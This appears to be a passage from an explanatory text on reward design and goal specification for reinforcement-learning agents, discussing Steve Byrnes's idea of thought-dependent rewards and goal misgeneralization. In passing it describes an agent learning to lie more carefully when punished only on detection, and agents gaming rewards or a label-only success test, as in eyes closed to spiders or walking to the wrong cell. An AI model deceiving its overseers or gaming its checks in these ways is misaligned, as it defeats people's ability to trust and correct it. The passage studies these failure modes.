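An instruction uses what a model can represent, but rewards usually depend only on what happens outside the agent. Steve Byrnes argues that this is a serious weakness for very capable agents. If people punish lying only when they notice it, they are punishing the agent for getting caught, and it may learn to lie more carefully.

Byrnes proposes studying rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. For example, a reward function meant to make an agent avoid spiders might subtract 1 whenever a spider is in view, but this would teach a Q-learner to close its eyes. People stay uneasy with their eyes closed because they still believe the spider is there. They also feel bad when they learn that a friend far away is suffering, though nothing in front of them has changed.

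Byrnes proposes that the brain has a detector for other people, which it trains using simple built-in cues such as faces and voices. The detector learns only while somebody is present, but at other times it still responds to thoughts that resemble those it learned to recognise. It can therefore produce a reward for a thought about an absent friend, and the friend's absence doesn't train that response away. An artificial agent would need a program that reads its internal activity and passes the result to the reward function.

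Exploration bonuses based on prediction errors are a modest version of this, since they depend on the state of a network as well as on the screen. But Byrnes's version requires the agent to have a model of the world in which a recognisable pattern of activity represents a person's suffering, and that pattern has to be similar whether the person is present or only imagined. The designer also needs a cue reliable enough to train the detector. A Q-table contains no pattern that represents suffering, and its entries would be the same whether the friend was well or not.

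This is still a research direction. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has found a reward function of this kind that would make a powerful agent safe, and that one that worked in testing might generalise badly. For example, an agent might feel compassion for other AI systems but not for people.

### Goals in the agent's own terms

All these methods can specify a goal only in terms the agent can represent, and training largely determines those terms. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that the goal itself shapes the representation. Someone walking to the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but if they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues add that subjects in an experiment may not represent the task as the experimenter does.

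Goal misgeneralization can also affect a goal-conditioned agent. In CoinRun, for example, the agent could learn that "get the coin" means "run to the end". In single-goal training, the agent seeks states that are far from the goal but have a similar representation, just as it seeks the goal itself.

The corridor learner can fail even more simply. Suppose cells 3 and 10 have the same label, and the designer asks for the cell with that label, meaning cell 10, but the agent walks to cell 3. If the success test checks only the label, this counts as a success, and hindsight replay reinforces this behavior. If the test checks the real position, the agent runs into perceptual aliasing again, and describing the goal more carefully wouldn't help.
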